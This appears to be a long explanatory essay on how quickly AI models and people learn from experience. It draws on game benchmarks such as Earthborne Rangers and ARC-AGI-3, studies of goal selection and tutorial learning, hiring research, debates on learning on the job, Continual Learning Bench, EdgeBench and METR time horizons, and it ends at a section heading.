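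The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. Trouble seeing a board may have held models back on the grid puzzles, but it matters little here because the game uses cards for almost everything. Players build their own deck beforehand, so the game requires long-term strategy as well as good tactics on every turn. The part that Epoch uses takes a person two to four hours to play through, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

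Each model got the rulebook, a card database and a map, and played the same five in-game days 10 or 30 times. Epoch told it to aim for the highest possible score in the final fifth of its playthroughs, and encouraged it to take notes and learn from its mistakes. A model with 30 playthroughs could therefore experiment freely in the first 24.

A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, and an expert got 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all scored far below that, and none of them visibly improved over 30 playthroughs. Epoch guessed that the models still did better than many new human players, who it thought would achieve between 0 and 8 objectives on their first try, mostly towards the lower end. The newest models also started from a higher score than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which were about a year older, but they learned no faster.

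This comparison had little human data. The expert figure came from one experienced player's memory of a recent playthrough, so in July nobody knew how fast an ordinary beginner improves at the game.

### Where a lesson can get lost

To get better from one game to the next, a player has to try different things, notice what went wrong, keep a record of the lesson and act on it later. The models had trouble with all of these.

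The models explored very little. According to Epoch, the best possible score with the strongest deck might be twice that with the weakest, so choosing a deck is the most important decision in a playthrough. Players pick one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which makes 32 basic types of deck. Every model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used nothing else. If anything, newer models explored less. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many types as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the ones that counted.

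The models' handling of "fatigue" suggests that they also failed to notice, or at least to correct, their most harmful mistake. Fatigue, the game's version of damage, removes cards from the top of the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so the cards serve as health, time and resources. An expert deals with hostile creatures and obstacles first, using few cards, then goes after objectives. The models often rushed at the objectives and took the damage.

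| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | About 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | About 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | About 5.3 |

These figures fit a 24-card deck that loses one card a round in normal play and another 2.1 to fatigue, which would last about 7.7 rounds (24 / 3.1). A model that halved its fatigue losses would get about four more rounds each day. Over 30 playthroughs of five days, a model played more than a thousand rounds, so it had plenty of evidence that its way of playing wasted cards.

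The models had trouble keeping lessons because of how their memory worked. When a model's input gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. This happens several times in each playthrough of this test, so a lesson survives only if it gets into the summary or the model's notes. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI's page of current methods and results, describes an audit by an outside organisation, Generality Labs. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy.

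They also thought that the test might measure continual learning but made it harder than necessary. Epoch's own experiments give some support to this. When compaction happened at 250,000 tokens rather than near the model's limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Each difference is worth two or three objectives, and neither has anything to do with how well a model understands the game.

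To check whether models could use lessons someone else had learned, Epoch gave them a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. They achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. If poor notes had been the only problem, the guide should have helped more. Epoch later wrote a new guide that recommends a particular deck and lists the steps to a high score, and it had a larger effect. The models were much better at following specific steps than at turning general advice into good play. However, the new guide is a weaker test of learning because it leaves the models little to work out.

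### Thirteen people and some newer models

Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, Epoch had people learn the game under nearly the same conditions. It recruited 15 people through its researchers' personal and professional contacts and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out early. The others each had up to ten playthroughs and were scored on the better of their last two. Some had played the game or similar ones before. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives.

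GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released around the beginning of September, soon got a perfect score on over half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. It had found a card that lets the player skip much of the travel and fatigue management. The best human player used the same card. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had realised how powerful it was. Epoch then banned it because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could discover "one weird trick". The ban makes the game less useful for answering Newman's question, since discovering such a trick is close to what the mathematician does.

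A high score doesn't prove that a model learned by playing, however. The card was in the database from the beginning, and a strong enough reader might have seen its potential before the first turn. Epoch therefore calculates a learning gain. It takes a model's score at the end of ten playthroughs and subtracts its score in a separate run with only two, in which it has to do its best immediately. (Some broader tests of learning from experience include games too. Snorkel AI (2026) lists strategic game-playing among the six domains of Continual Learning Bench, and *EdgeBench* has interactive games among its 134 long tasks.)

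In the July audit, the gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have more recently become the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The failure Epoch reported in July had largely disappeared within about five months.

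Epoch calculates the human gain a little differently, subtracting a person's score in their first two playthroughs from their score in the last two. People knew the early games didn't count, so they might have tried less hard, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Epoch read through their games and saw no one waste a playthrough. If the human gain is exaggerated, the models are even closer to people than the title suggests.

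Epoch has noticed that more capable models take better notes and also make larger gains. Better notes could explain the whole difference, but improvements at other stages of learning may also contribute. Suppose a lesson gets through each of the four stages, from trying something to acting on what it taught, 70 per cent of the time. Then only 24 per cent of lessons improve the player's game (0.7⁴). If the success rate at each stage rises to 90 per cent, 66 per cent of lessons do. Modest progress at every stage can therefore look like a sudden new ability to learn, even though no component was missing before.

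More practice at similar games could also have helped. In July, Epoch thought that focused training would probably raise scores and that AI companies hadn't made it a priority. Models have also improved quickly at another card game, Slay the Spire. In October they were winning over 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest, but a few months earlier they could barely win. However, the game is popular, and there is plenty of advice online about how to play it.

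### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles, gives players no instructions, whereas Earthborne Rangers comes with a rulebook. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as abstract, turn-based worlds. Players have to act to find out what their actions do, work out how the world works, decide what the goal must be and plan a way to reach it. Like the grid puzzles, the games assume only basic knowledge. They leave out familiar pictures but keep objects, which Dubey's players found harder to do without than pictures of keys and fires.

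Before launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it didn't select for skill at puzzles. They got through about nine games in a 90-minute session and earned $115 plus $5 for each game they completed. People can solve every game, but as with ARC-AGI-2, this doesn't mean that each person can solve them all. ARC Prize set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Leaving out the players who failed makes the standard harder to beat.

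Counting actions tests sample efficiency unusually directly, because each action is one piece of experience with the game. At launch, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, R&D World reports. ARC Prize expected action counts to keep separating people from machines, because even an AI system that eventually solved a game would probably need far more exploration than a person.

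That expectation lasted until September 2026, when OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model had scored 99.9 per cent. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it used about half as many. By this measure, it learns an unfamiliar game from less experience than a typical successful person does.

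Astra's score depended heavily on what it could remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, the system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it gets long.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Own notes only | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
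| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model and the games are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from whether the system keeps its reasoning. Astra did almost perfectly at every setting when its reasoning was preserved, but fell more than 35 points short without it, even at the maximum setting. Preserving the reasoning also cut the cost of the run at the high setting from about $41,000 to $19,000, presumably because Astra didn't have to keep working out the same things.

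Of all the game tests, this one most clearly separates deciding what to write down from exploring, inferring rules and planning. Astra could explore, infer rules and plan well enough to solve nearly everything, but it still lost a large part of its score when it had to decide for itself what to write down. Its notes were fairly good even so. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, which recorded the length of each moving part and the order in which to change them.

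The comparison with people is harder to interpret. ARC Prize's volunteers had no scratch pad, so they had to remember every failed experiment, while Astra had a detailed record. Astra may have needed fewer actions partly because it forgot less, rather than because it inferred more. The count of actions also leaves out the many possibilities a model can consider before each move, just as it leaves out EfficientZero's simulated games. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

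### Choosing what to practise

In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover a goal that is already set. Outside games, people often have to choose what to learn, and even a skilled learner can gain little from a poor choice. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of 175 people with those of five language models.

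The players took the role of apprentice alchemists who could brew six potions. Each potion needed two or four ingredients in the right order, and players had to find that order by trial and error. Some of the longer recipes built on shorter ones. After a little practice, they played 144 rounds, each time choosing a potion and then trying a recipe for it. Nobody told them to learn all six or paid them for doing so. At the end, they took a surprise test on every potion, along with two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others.

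People got 40 per cent of their recipes right during the free rounds and 64 per cent on the test. They spent much of the free period on potions they hadn't mastered, so they failed often but learned more. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B beat people during the free rounds, then did much worse on the test. They had found a recipe that worked and kept making the same potion.

People also searched in a more orderly way. Many went through the ingredients from top to bottom, trying the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. This method requires remembering only the last combination, not every failure. People used it about 13 times each on average, and none of the models showed a similar pattern.

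Among the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got almost everything right on the test of the six potions and came close to people on the two new ones. So a language model of that generation could explore well without being told to. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but when they had GPT-5 and Qwen3 reason step by step, the drop between the free rounds and the test was smaller.

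The experiment measures what models tend to do, which may differ from what they can do. A model that isn't told about a later test might sensibly repeat the recipe that works. But in Earthborne Rangers, Epoch had told the models that their early games were for learning, and Opus 4.8 still stuck to very few decks. So at least some models in mid-2026 explored too little even when they had good reason to explore.

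### Learning from somebody else's lessons

A good teacher has already done the exploring and noticed the usual mistakes, so the learner only has to remember the lesson and use it. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, tested this part of the skill with 72 chess videos on 12 openings. They used 48 videos for learning and based 110 multiple-choice questions on the other 24.

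The system keeps the model's weights fixed and writes a textbook. It makes up questions from each video and keeps those that the model gets wrong without help. It then drafts chapters, checks which questions the model still gets wrong, and rewrites the relevant chapters. A new version replaces the old one only if it raises the score. To answer a question later, the model reads the table of contents and opens the three most promising chapters.

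With the textbook, GPT-5.2's score on the 110 questions rose from 37 to 65 per cent. Searching the raw subtitles of the same 48 videos left it at 37 per cent, and turning on the model's reasoning mode lowered it to 31 per cent. The model evidently lacked knowledge in a form it could use, and longer reasoning couldn't supply that. The textbook was also shorter than the subtitles, at about 106,000 tokens compared with 598,000.

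The researchers then had GPT-5.2 play against itself, giving the textbook to only one side. They started 20 games from each opening and used a strong chess program, Stockfish, to judge the positions. After two moves the sides were level. After three, the player with the textbook had the better position in 69 per cent of games, but this fell to 62.5 per cent after five. Its moves were still poor, as each of the first three was on average 0.88 pawns worse than Stockfish's choice, compared with 1.43 for the player without the textbook.

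A second subject was features of the image editor Photoshop. Another model, given a textbook, answered nearly 99 per cent of the questions that had guided the textbook's writing, but only about half of those from new videos. Without the textbook, it answered 21 per cent of the new questions. The model had clearly gained something general from the textbook, but far less than its score on the familiar questions would suggest.

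The system also did some of the work that a human student does alone. Every practice question came with a reference answer, so the system could always detect the model's mistakes. In Earthborne Rangers, the models had to detect their own mistakes from a low score and a shrinking deck.

The textbook GPT-5.2 wrote helped three other models without any changes, raising the score of one of them, Kimi K2.5, from 32 to 61 per cent. So one AI system can extract and store a lesson, and a different one can use it. A laboratory could improve either ability without changing the other, and a model that does badly at a new game may need improvement in only one.

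## Picking up a new job

Newman's third case is the new employee. Much of what the employee has to learn isn't written down anywhere, and a good deal of it would be wrong at another company. The rules of an unfamiliar game, by contrast, could all be written down.

### What there is to learn

Suppose Maya has spent five years buying supplies for hotels and now starts buying for a hospital. She already knows how to compare quotes and read a contract, but she has to learn the rest of the job in her first months.

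| What she learns | Example | How she learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | One of the two glove suppliers closes on Fridays | Someone tells her |
| Procedures | Large orders need two signatures and a budget code | She does it once with a colleague, then alone |
| Local conventions | "Urgent" means today from the surgeons but this week from the laboratory | She gets it wrong once or twice and sees the pattern |
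| People | The head pharmacist ignores email but answers the phone | She notices over several weeks |
| Judgement | Which shortages will become serious | She makes a decision and finds out months later |

Facts, conventions and judgement take very different amounts of experience to learn. Maya needs to hear a fact only once, if she remembers it. Working out a convention from a couple of misunderstandings is like finding the rule in a grid puzzle, except that nobody tells her which examples belong together. Developing judgement is more like learning to spot hazards on the road. If a serious shortage threatens once a month, she gets about a dozen examples a year, and many are hard to interpret because the threat might have passed whatever she did.

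So a single job involves several kinds of learning from the earlier cases. People might still use one ability for all of them. If so, someone who is quick at one kind of learning in the table should be quick at the others.

### Does one ability predict who learns quickly?

Armed forces have some of the best data on this, because they give recruits the same entrance tests and then train them for very different work. In 1991 the psychologists Malcolm Ree and James Earles analysed the records of 78,041 US Air Force recruits who had each trained for one of 82 jobs. All had taken ten tests, on subjects from vocabulary and arithmetic to mechanics and electronics. Ree and Earles used statistics to split the scores into a part that all the tests shared, which measures the general factor, and parts specific to certain tests. They checked how well each part predicted recruits' final training grades.

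The general part predicted grades best, and adding all the specific parts raised the correlation by only about 0.02 on average. Once Ree and Earles knew a recruit's general score, knowing that the recruit was especially good at, say, mechanics hardly improved the prediction.

Three years later, Olea and Ree found much the same among about 4,000 student pilots, whose results included flying as well as classroom work. The specific parts helped a little more with the pilots, mainly because the tests included questions about aviation, and students who already knew about aircraft had a head start.

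These results are good evidence for one ability, if "ability" means something on which people differ. However, a training course mostly teaches facts and procedures, and trainers often grade it with written tests, which resemble the entrance tests. How well people do the job afterwards reflects the other rows of Maya's table more.

In a 1998 review of 85 years of research on personnel selection, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that general mental ability correlates 0.56 with success in training and 0.51 with performance in jobs of medium complexity. Hunter had earlier found that ability affects performance mostly through knowledge of the job, which suggests that able people do better largely because they learn more of what the job requires.

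The raw correlations are much lower than these estimates, partly because employers have data only on people they hired. If they hired mostly high scorers, scores vary less among staff than among applicants, which lowers the correlation. If the correlation is 0.30 among staff and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, the standard correction gives 1.5 × 0.30 / √(1 + 0.30² × (1.5² − 1)), or about 0.43.

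Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that psychologists had overused this correction. In many of the studies, employers had tested existing employees they had hired on other grounds, so there was little narrowing to correct for. Their estimate for job performance was 0.31. In 2024 Sackett and another group used only studies from this century and got 0.22.

We can convert a correlation *r* into the chance that, of two randomly chosen people, the one who scores higher also performs better. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

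| Estimate | Outcome | Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Training | 0.56 | 69% |
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Job performance | 0.51 | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Job performance | 0.31 | 60% |
| Sackett and another group, 2024 | Job performance | 0.22 | 57% |

A coin toss would give 50 per cent, so on the newer estimates general ability is a fairly weak guide to which of two people will do a job better. Some of the remaining variation will come from effort, health or a supervisor's liking for someone, none of which is a way of learning. But the estimates are also consistent with there being many people who learn procedures quickly but are slow to learn what their colleagues want.

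### Why Patel still hired a person

Patel thinks language models lack employees' ability to get better at their jobs. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he reported spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to help produce his show. He rated them five out of ten at rewriting transcripts, picking out clips and co-writing essays, all short tasks involving only language. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He could not give a model the same kind of feedback.

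Patel compares teaching a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Models did adapt within a session. After Patel had rewritten about four paragraphs of an essay, a model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost its understanding of his style when the session ended. A written summary didn't reliably preserve what a model had learned either. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for it.

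Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might need. Patel reasoned that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, so the spending suggests that the companies don't expect that soon.

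One answer is that a company can teach a skill once and give it to every copy of the model. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. But the training would have to fit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and each of her many other small tasks would need its own training.

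The argument from spending is weaker than the one from the biologist's job. Harlow's monkeys became fast learners by working through hundreds of pairs of objects, and a model might become one by practising with many different office tools. A commenter on the December essay suggests this, comparing it to the way pretraining gave models common sense. If so, companies would build a general learner through this practice, and their spending on it would be little evidence of how far off such a learner is.

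### Is the difference one of kind?

Greenblatt, replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, agreed that learning on the job matters but disputed that machines do it in a fundamentally different way. He thinks people mostly learn at work by seeing for themselves, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work like this too. He said current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each correction, but that these are differences of degree and models are improving on both.

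His division matters for Newman's question because judging one's own work is different from sample efficiency. Maya could learn quickly from every correction and still make the same mistake for months if nobody pointed it out and she couldn't see it herself. Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most work. Models at the time did worse than people on software tasks that took a person three hours, which is too short for much learning on the job. He thought the models failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own.

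In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz blamed some of the trouble on how Patel used the models. If four rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model his style, Patel could save a set of examples and include them in every prompt. He could also write the reason for an improvement into the code, as programmers do for each other. Mowshowitz also thinks Patel underestimates the cost of training people. Many employees bring in less than they cost for years, and American doctors need an undergraduate degree, four years of medical school and then a residency that loses money and depends on subsidies.

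These are fair points about facts, procedures and style, but they help less with what Patel's editors know and have never put into words, because someone has to notice a lesson before saving it. The comparison with doctors also mixes two kinds of learning. Medical school is closer to a model's pretraining, while Patel's complaint is about learning on the job, which is more like what a doctor learns after joining a particular hospital.

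A company might also get round poor sample efficiency by using many copies. According to the reply beneath the December essay, a group of AI agents might need a thousand times as much data as a person to get good at something, but would still learn new jobs faster than people do if tens of thousands of copies collected that data. This works only for skills that many copies can practise at once, which rules out winning a war. It also wouldn't help much with learning that the head pharmacist dislikes email, because there is only one head pharmacist to learn from.

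Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, draws a different conclusion from the same need for data. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that models will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, where data arrives slowly and mistakes are expensive. His co-author Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asks whether models could learn this from games, code and simulations instead. Narayanan agrees that if they could, it would count strongly against his view.

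### Cotra's prediction

In *AI Timelines*, a written debate that Habryka published in 2023, Cotra predicted that the first AI systems to transform the economy would learn new skills less efficiently than people do. She thought they would also have less to learn, because what a model picks up in training, which she called its "ancestral memory", already covers most human professions. Developers could also have the model reason aloud about the lessons of its experience and store them in an outside memory that it consults later.

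She was unimpressed by what people had called learning in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Given a few English sentences with French translations, it would translate the next one. But it had already learned both languages in training, and the examples only showed that the task was translation. GPT-4 could learn some new games from a description, but she thought this ability lagged far behind its coding and wasn't on track to reach human level.

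Her doubts about in-context learning have held up worst. Less than three years after she wrote, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the human standard on games it had never seen. A participant in the 2023 debate had described a quite similar test to Ege Erdil, the most sceptical of the three forecasters. In it, an AI system trained on some kinds of video game would become decent at a shooter, an entirely different kind, after about an hour of trying. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would make him expect powerful AI substantially sooner. Astra's games are simpler than the shooter, and its result came a year later than the date Erdil gave.

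For the rest of her prediction to hold, stored knowledge and written notes only had to be good enough to get the work done, not as good as human learning. The relevant evidence therefore comes from jobs and long projects rather than games.

### Do people learn long projects as they go?

Long projects are a good test of whether stored experience can replace learning, because people might be relying on stored experience too. In an online debate among AI forecasters, one participant thought models struggled with long projects because of how they are trained. A model predicts the next word trillions of times, then practises millions of short tasks, but never has to adapt over days until a user gives it a task that long.

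Another participant agreed only partly, and described people whose only practice was a wide variety of hard school projects of about eight hours each. These people would probably struggle at the start of a year-long project, the participant said, but would learn how to do it from the project itself, with no further training.

The first participant replied that people who do research well have usually finished a few projects of similar length before. While teaching philosophy as a graduate student, this participant had met students who had only written three-paragraph essays and struggled with long, serious papers. People need only a few long projects to become decent at them, but the participant saw this as ordinary human sample efficiency rather than anything specific to long projects.

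By this point they agreed on almost everything, including that a person needs few long projects, perhaps one, and that a model would need many more. A student who struggles with a first long paper usually still hands it in, and does better on the second. It is hard to say whether the student learned during the first project or benefited from having done it, because the same hours of work could explain either.

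A third participant thought evolution must have supplied a basic grasp of long-term planning, because nobody completes enough long projects in a lifetime to learn it from scratch. If so, the year-long project depends on inherited knowledge, and a machine would have to get the equivalent some other way.

A model might also fail at long tasks without having any trouble learning. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes five steps in a row 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵) but fifty steps only 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, those figures rise to 95 and 61 per cent, so a small gain in reliability helps much more on long tasks than on short ones. The calculation assumes that one mistake fails the whole task, whereas people usually notice their mistakes and recover. Even so, a model that improves on long tasks hasn't necessarily become better at learning.

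### Six jobs with something to discover

To test learning directly, researchers have to give a model a series of tasks in the same setting and check whether the early ones help with the later ones. Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, does this in six domains, each with a hidden pattern that no model could know from its training. In one, an agent predicts furniture sales at three stores but sees only one store's figures from the past year. In another, it tracks radio transmitters that go silent for long stretches. The other four are fixing bugs in two codebases, estimating patient survival from five studies that label their data differently, playing poker against opponents with predictable habits, and answering questions about a database with obscure column names. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task.

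In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions and may run up to 15 exploratory queries on each. A correct answer earns one point, minus a fifteenth of a point for every query, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, scored 22.05 points with access to its earlier experience and 8.20 without. Its learning gain was therefore 13.85 of a possible 31.80 points, or 43.6 per cent. No agent could reach 100 per cent, because a score of 40 would require answering even the first question without querying the database.

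Asawa and colleagues averaged these percentages over the six domains, but their detailed results allow the same calculation for each domain. All three systems in this table run Sonnet 4.6. One keeps its whole history in the input, Claude Code summarises its history when it gets long, and the third carries forward only its own notes.

| Domain | Whole history | Claude Code | Own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
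| Furniture sales | 71% | 65% | 75% |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 11% |
| Radio transmitters | 24% | 35% | 23% |
| Fixing bugs | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Patient survival | 7% | −13% | 16% |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −25% |
| Average | 25% | 24% | 18% |

The same model learned a lot about furniture sales and almost nothing about poker. Sales forecasting alone accounts for nearly half of the best system's average. These results don't show a single "ability to learn a job", although the domains also differ in how much there is to discover and how clearly the feedback reveals it.

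Comparing the columns helps assess Cotra's idea that written notes could make up for weak in-context learning. Notes worked best for sales, where a few growth rates summarise most of what matters. In poker, the model played worse with its notes than with no memory at all. Asawa and colleagues found that stored lessons often became misleading generalisations or went out of date. For example, the researchers changed the database halfway through the database task, which made some of what the agent had learned wrong.

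Memory systems designed for the purpose did not solve this. Plain in-context learning, which keeps the whole history, clearly beat some of them and drew with another. ACE, which updates a playbook after every task, cost about twice as much to run as the best plain system and had a gain of only 8.6 per cent. Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, had a gain of 20.2 per cent with GPT-5.4, against 20.1 for plain in-context learning. The current leaderboard from Asawa and colleagues has slightly different figures, with Mem0 ahead by 22.4 per cent to 18.9 on the same model.

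Two of the failures resemble those of a bad new employee. In the sales task, an agent decided that its forecast for a king-size bed in New York had been too high, so it predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. When its next score was slightly lower, it decided that the forecast had been too low and predicted a rise to 580 within five years. It let the latest feedback override everything it had learned about the long run. In the survival task, another agent had seen several studies that measured family history and memory. When a later study lacked those columns, the agent decided that the patient groups they defined "don't apply here" and gave all 28 groups the same estimate.

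The first agent learned too much from one sample, and the second failed to use what it had already seen. Learning more from each piece of feedback, which is one sense of sample efficiency, would have made the first agent's mistake worse. Good judgement at work also requires knowing when a single result is weak evidence.

The leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems, the newest from April 2026. Asawa and colleagues are working on human scores, but the leaderboard has none yet, so we don't know whether 25 per cent is poor or close to what a person would score.

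### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench*, released by the Chinese company ByteDance in July 2026, is much more encouraging. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, formal mathematics, games and professional work in fields such as finance and law. Experts estimate that a task would take a person 57 hours on average. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests without limit, and when it submits its work, a hidden judge returns a score or a diagnosis.

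The researchers found that the average score rises along an S-shaped curve:

score after time *t* = *S* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^β)

Here *S* is the score the agent approaches over time, *m* is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steeply the score rises. If β is 1, the agent reaches half of *S* at time *m*, two-thirds at twice *m* and four-fifths at four times *m*, so each further gain takes much longer than the last. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, so it reached about three-quarters of its twelve-hour score in a sixth of the time.

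The curve fits the averages almost perfectly. The researchers explain its shape by supposing that each solved part of a task makes neighbouring parts easier. Progress is therefore slow both when the agent has solved little and when little remains. But three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the fit only weakly supports this explanation.

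To compare models, the researchers selected 18 tasks on which first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points on average. They define *learning speed* as the number of points a model then gains in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5, and across the leading models it doubled roughly every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their previous best score, though these models did not always submit more often.

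Learners with the same starting score can have different knowledge. If two people both write a poor first draft, the one who knows more about the subject will make better use of an editor's comments. Some of the rise in learning speed could therefore come from better stored knowledge or better engineering, with no change in how much a model learns from each piece of feedback.

*EdgeBench* also measures improvement differently. It records the agent's best score so far, so a bad idea wastes time but can't lower the score. The agent keeps working on the same task, while in Continual Learning Bench it has to apply what it learned to the next one. It also gets an unusually large amount of feedback. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, and only 27 of those submissions raised its best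 score by at least 0.1 points. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run.

These differences explain how the same generation of models could look like fast learners here and slow ones at Earthborne Rangers. An agent that can test 224 versions doesn't need to learn much from each. Maya can't show her manager 224 versions of an order, and she won't hear for months whether she was right about a shortage. Still, the gravitational-wave agent did more than blind trial and error. It used the judge's breakdown of its score to find its weakest component, the speed and separation of the two black holes. It then made 17 submissions in an hour and raised that component from 64.2 to 89.0.

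Opus 4.8 also made use of its own history, since it scored higher working straight through than with fresh attempts. After 12 hours, it scored 4.4 points higher when its input could hold a million tokens, and so more of that history, than when it could hold 200,000. It could save notes and files in both cases. As in the database task, notes helped but didn't fully replace the record itself.

### Working without learning the job

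Stored knowledge, the other half of Cotra's prediction, has done better than notes. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes half the time. This *time horizon* was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reports that it now reaches up to 27 hours and doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks are software tasks with checkable answers. A model doesn't get weeks to settle in before it starts a task, so it relies on what it learned in training and what it can find out during the task.

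The people whose times METR uses are usually outsiders as well. In an earlier study, from 2025, METR found that skilled contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If that ratio held for the new tasks, 27 hours of an outsider's work would take someone who knew the code about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. Most of what Maya gains in her first year is probably this kind of familiarity. She makes the same decisions as a newcomer would, but no longer has to find everything out first.

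A model can often do a job without becoming an insider. Patel notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that an AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. In software, the code records much of what a newcomer needs to know, which may be one reason models do so well there. They do worse on some other office work. The website that hosts the leaderboard from Asawa and colleagues also lists results for WorkplaceAgents, a test of professional assignments, where the best model passes 21 per cent. In MBABench 2.0, which asks for financial models in spreadsheets, the best passes 16 per cent. These scores could reflect less practice in training as well as missing knowledge of the workplace.

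A longer time horizon also doesn't mean a model can do a job. A year of Maya's work may take 2,000 hours, but it consists of thousands of small tasks that involve the same suppliers, habits and people. A model that can handle a 27-hour task could do almost any one of them if it can find the information it needs. But if it keeps nothing from one task to the next, it has to find that information again each time, and it can't look up what Maya learned from her mistakes.

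## People tested on many kinds of learning

General ability predicts how well Air Force recruits do in training, but a final grade measures how much a recruit had learned by the end, not how quickly they learned it. To find out whether people who learn one thing quickly also learn other things quickly, researchers have to teach the same people several things and measure their progress on each.

### Woodrow's practice experiments

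Herbert Woodrow, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, tested people on many kinds of learning in the 1930s. In a 1946 article, "The ability to learn", he argued that people have no general ability to learn. Someone who gained a lot from practising one task didn't reliably gain much from practising another, and intelligence tests hardly predicted who would gain.

*The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (Woodrow, 1938) reports one of the experiments behind this. In it, 56 people practised seven tasks on 39 days. They added rows of numbers, replaced letters with digits, copied patterns of dots from memory, solved anagrams, crossed out vowels according to a complicated rule, estimated lengths and drew tiny gates as fast as they could. Practice clearly improved their scores. The average for adding, for instance, rose from 47 to 86.

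Woodrow then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden dimensions that could explain a set of correlations. He found none that was common to all seven gains, or even to most of them. The dimension most like general intelligence correlated noticeably with only one gain, in crossing out vowels, and that correlation was just 0.35. Another dimension, however, correlated 0.91 with the gain in crossing out vowels and 0.50 with the gain in replacing letters. Both tasks require quick attention to detail, so people may have several narrow learning abilities even if they have no general one.

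### How subtraction can hide a shared ability

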